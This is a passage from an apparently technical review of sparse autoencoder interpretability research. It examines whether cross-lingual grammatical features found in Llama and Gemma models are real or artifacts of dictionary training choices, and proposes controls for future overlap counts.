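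The difference between layers probably matters most for grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues looked halfway through the model, where Harrasse and colleagues found the most sharing, while language-specific features become more common in later layers. Jing and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese fits this pattern, with more overlap in the first half of the model than in the second. Repeating the count for plural at every layer of Llama-3-8B would test the explanation directly. If it is right, overlap should fall in the last layers, and the features that replace the shared ones should promote the plural endings of particular languages.

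## Tests of whether the dictionary creates or hides sharing

Every count of shared dictionary features depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Brinkmann and colleagues trained one SAE per model, using mostly English text and a single dictionary size. Changing any of these choices could change how many features French and Turkish appear to share, even if the model stayed the same. Researchers have tested the effects of most of these choices, though rarely on grammar.

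### A dictionary trained mostly on English

To check that their dictionary worked for other languages, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. They computed

loss recovered = (L_reconstructed − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

where

- L_original is the loss of the unaltered model;
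- L_reconstructed is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the activations, leaving out the error;
- L_zero is the loss with zeros in place of the activations.

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
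| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

The scale is flattering, because zeroing a whole layer ruins the model. Suppose it raises the loss by 10 in every language. The reconstruction then raises the loss by 0.74 in English and 1.88 in Chinese, which multiplies perplexity by about 2 and 6.5. (The real cost of zeroing probably varies between languages, so the scores are only roughly comparable.)

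Indonesian scores higher than German, so closeness to English doesn't explain the ranking. Finnish and Turkish, which build words from long chains of suffixes, are near the bottom. The dictionary may be losing some of the grammar in those suffixes, but an average over all tokens can't confirm this. The table omits 15 of the 23 languages in the overlap count, including Hindi, Arabic and Russian, and covers only the Llama dictionary.

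Training the dictionary on English could make languages look more alike than they are. Suppose the model's plural direction is (1, 0) in English and (0.8, 0.6) in Turkish, and the dictionary contains only the English one. A Turkish plural of strength 5 adds (4, 3) to the vector. The English feature captures (4, 0), and the remaining (0, 3) goes into the reconstruction error. An overlap count would then include one plural feature for both languages and leave out the part specific to Turkish.

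The dictionary could also hide sharing. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a dictionary trained mostly on English text gains little from including a direction for it. If the model used the same direction for feminine nouns in French and Spanish, that direction could end up in the reconstruction error for both languages and be left out of any count of shared features.

A probe trained only on the reconstruction error would test for both problems. If it detected Turkish plurals almost as well as a probe trained on the full vector, the dictionary would be missing a lot of information about number in Turkish. If the same probe also detected plurals from the Finnish errors, the two languages would share information about number that the dictionary doesn't contain.

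### English-only and multilingual dictionaries

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) includes a controlled comparison of training languages. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained pairs of SAEs with identical settings, one on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. They trained each SAE on about 123 million tokens.

They tested control over the output language, not grammar. A prompt might ask in German for a translation of an English sentence, while steering pushed the model to answer in Arabic. The steering vector was the average feature strengths on Arabic text minus the average on the other languages. The table shows one of the best layers for each model, with translation quality measured by COMET, an automatic score for which higher is better:

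| Model and layer | Dictionary | Output in the intended language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | English only | 61% | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Public (Llama Scope) | 0.1% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | English only | 52% | 73.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54% | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | Public (Gemma Scope) | 45% | 61.8 |

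The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently gives more reliable control, but the differences at these layers are small, and in Llama the English-only dictionary produced the intended language more often. Gains are larger at some other layers, such as layer 13 of Llama, where COMET is 66 with the multilingual dictionary and 60 with the English-only one.

An English-only dictionary evidently keeps enough information to tell many languages apart. This is only partly reassuring about the Brinkmann dictionary. A steering vector combines many features, so it can work even if no single feature fits Arabic well, whereas an overlap count measures each feature separately.

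The public Llama dictionary failed almost completely. *Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes this partly to the dictionary's English-heavy training text, but the researchers' own English-only dictionary worked, so something else must be largely responsible. Tumurchuluun and colleagues' comparison of two dictionaries has a similar weakness.

One result is tentative evidence that a dictionary can create apparent sharing. At every layer, the languages looked less distinct in Llama Scope's features than in the residual stream. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the other languages from each language's average vector, correlated the resulting differences, and calculated how much of the variation lay along a single axis. They treated a larger share as a sign that the languages were more alike.

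But this measure also treats languages at opposite ends of the axis as alike. With only two languages, the two difference vectors would be exact opposites, and the measure would always indicate complete sharing. It is less misleading with 21 languages, but the result is still weak evidence about features for plural or past tense.

The researchers released both sets of dictionaries, so the plural count would be fairly easy to repeat with each. If the overlap between French and Turkish were much lower with the multilingual dictionary than with the English-trained one, the English training would be a likely cause of the higher figure.

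### Features in a network with random weights

A more basic objection is that SAEs find interpretable features even in models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and others randomised those too.

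For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. It then used each label to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. In a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, they worked about as well as chance.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that text already has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Multiplying both sides of the SAE equation by any matrix W gives

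Wx = Wb + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Wvᵢ + Wε(x)

Multiplying by a matrix W changes each feature's direction from vᵢ to Wvᵢ but leaves its strength fᵢ(x) the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover the features. Real layers also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much this argument explains.

However, most features in random models responded to one token or a few, such as *trainers*, *papers* or *small*, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens.

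A random model could easily have a feature for *students* that a labeller would call "plural nouns". But it would have no obvious way to connect *students* with Finnish *taiteilijat*, "artists", because a model has to learn that link. The Llama feature that responds to both words is therefore unlikely to be the kind of artifact a random model could produce.

Sharing is harder to establish between related languages. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese all commonly mark the plural with -*s*. Where the tokenizer splits off that ending, a feature for the token *s* could look like a shared plural feature even in an untrained model. Repeating the overlap count on a randomised Llama-3-8B would show how many such features to expect.

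Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their objection is also weak against the translation experiments, because a random model can't translate a sentence, let alone switch it to the past tense.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then paired up the features to make the two dictionaries match as closely as possible. A feature counted as reappearing if it had the same partner by its direction and by the weights that detect it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

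For Pythia-160M, 42% of the features in a dictionary of 32,768 reappeared in a second dictionary. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% did. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear label may not reappear in another dictionary.

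The Brinkmann dictionary would probably show more than 30% agreement between seeds. It is smaller than the Llama dictionary that Paulo and Belrose tested, and it uses the gated design with a penalty on total feature strength. Both properties were associated with higher agreement in their tests.

Dependence on the seed weakens the claim that *one* feature represents plural more than the claim that languages share a representation of it. Feature 31536 responds to plurals in several languages, whatever other seeds produce. But another seed might produce one feature for plural people and another for plural objects, which would change the lists of 32 features and could change the overlap.

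In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and they looked for a close match to each feature in the other 95 dictionaries. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none.

| | Features in at least 95% of the other dictionaries | Features in at most 5% |
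|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate a feature, on average | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. The stable features' descriptions more often concerned syntactic roles and constructions, while unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

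A general plural feature should therefore be fairly stable, since plural nouns are common and come in many forms. A feature for one Turkish suffix would be rare in mostly English training text and might depend heavily on the seed. If so, a count from a single dictionary is more reliable for widely shared features than for language-specific ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues didn't compare languages, so this is an extrapolation.

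They also found that unstable features from different seeds occupy much the same region of the model's activation space, even when the individual directions don't match. Two SAEs can divide that region into different features. Comparing the regions that French and Turkish plural features occupy might therefore give more stable results than counting shared features.

### When one feature becomes two

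Dictionary size can raise or lower the overlap. In the earlier example, the plural direction was (1, 0) in English and (0.8, 0.6) in Turkish. A small dictionary trained on both languages might use a single direction halfway between them, about (0.95, 0.32). This would capture 90% of the squared length of either plural vector and be counted as one shared feature. A larger dictionary could include both original directions, which could then be counted as two language-specific features with no overlap, although their cosine similarity is 0.8.

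In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of dictionary size using eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Other features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions or combinations of features in the smaller ones.

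Combined features arise because they reduce the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Suppose a model represents "plural" and "French" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, but a single "French plural" feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41. A large dictionary might therefore contain a French plural feature and a Turkish plural feature even if the model uses the same plural direction for both languages.

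The same effect could help explain why singular and masculine overlap so much in the Brinkmann count, since the dictionary might combine two directions that are separate in the model.

Leask and colleagues developed a way to take such combinations apart. They trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. It described each original direction with about four parts on average. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the directions.

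Applying this method to a multilingual dictionary could show whether French plural and Turkish plural features have a common part. A simpler precaution is to repeat the count with several dictionary sizes and treat features with very similar directions as one. Studies of attention heads and learned directions also find sharing, which is valuable partly because their evidence doesn't depend on dictionary size.

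### One language in two alphabets

Because Serbian has two alphabets, researchers can change the tokens of a sentence without changing its words or grammar. In March 2026, Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test whether dictionary features follow spelling. The study covered five Gemma models and compared the features active at the last token of each sentence, using intersection over union:

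| Pair of sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both alphabets | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence in one alphabet, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell. The study used only 30 sets of sentences and didn't test whether the model uses the overlapping features.

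A later and larger study, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (June 2026), measured overlap at all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Average overlap was 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 for paraphrases within English, and 0.50 when the language changed from Serbian to Russian. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which share only their meaning, overlapped by 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. At layer 31, where about 22 features were active per sentence, the last two averages would correspond to roughly 13 and 5 shared features.

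Cyrillic Serbian needs about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, but differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. These results make it hard to argue that dictionary features merely track particular tokens. But they don't isolate grammar, because an English sentence and its Russian translation share a topic as well as having similar grammatical number and tense.

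Other evidence suggests a larger role for script. Karne cites Verma and colleagues (2026), who found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual non-Latin script activates largely different features. Such text is rare in many languages, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain part of the difference.

The June study also tested whether feature labels hold across languages. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels about content, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often those features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

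| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. The selection method exaggerates this gap, since every feature had to respond to the sentence in English and Russian but not in Serbian. The method doesn't explain the difference between Serbian's two alphabets, because neither form of Serbian was used to select features. Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian during training.

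A feature labelled "plural nouns" could have the same weakness, responding reliably in English but only sometimes in a language with little training text. It could still rank among the top 32 features for both languages, because the ranking depends on its total contribution, not on how many plurals it misses. To test this, researchers would need to measure how often the feature is active on plural nouns in each language.

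### The return of the neuron

All these problems come from training a dictionary. Researchers accepted them because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but work from autumn 2026 suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than they seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

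Counting the two signs separately makes sense for agreement because the neuron Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B promotes plural verbs with one sign and singular verbs with the other. Ignoring the sign would mean counting singular and plural as the same thing.

Neurons are part of the model, so counting them doesn't depend on an SAE's seed, dictionary size or training text. If the new findings also hold for grammar in multilingual models, neurons would be a good way to check the dictionary results. The check would still have limits, because two languages can use the same neurons in different combinations.

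### Checks for the next overlap count

The missing controls are affordable. Brinkmann and colleagues trained all their probes and SAEs in less than a week on one server with eight GPUs, and each SAE in *Multilingual Steering by Design* took about three hours on a single, faster GPU. A sound study of shared plural features could therefore report the following:

- Several seeds. With five dictionaries instead of one, researchers could report the range of overlaps between French and Turkish, and whether each dictionary has a feature like 31536. Good reconstruction is no substitute, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.
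- A balanced dictionary. Training one SAE on equal amounts of text in every language, and another on the same total amount of English, would show how much the training text affects the overlap. The study should also report reconstruction quality for every language in the count.
- A randomised model. Repeating the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much overlap comes from shared tokens such as -*s*. Keeping the trained embeddings in a second copy would show how much the embeddings add.
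- Activation-matched baselines. For each feature on the French and Turkish lists, researchers would draw a random substitute that is about as frequent and as strong in that language. If the substitute lists overlapped by 40% and the real ones by 50%, most of the apparent sharing could come from features that are simply common. An overlap of 5% between the substitutes would make the same 50% much stronger evidence for shared grammar.
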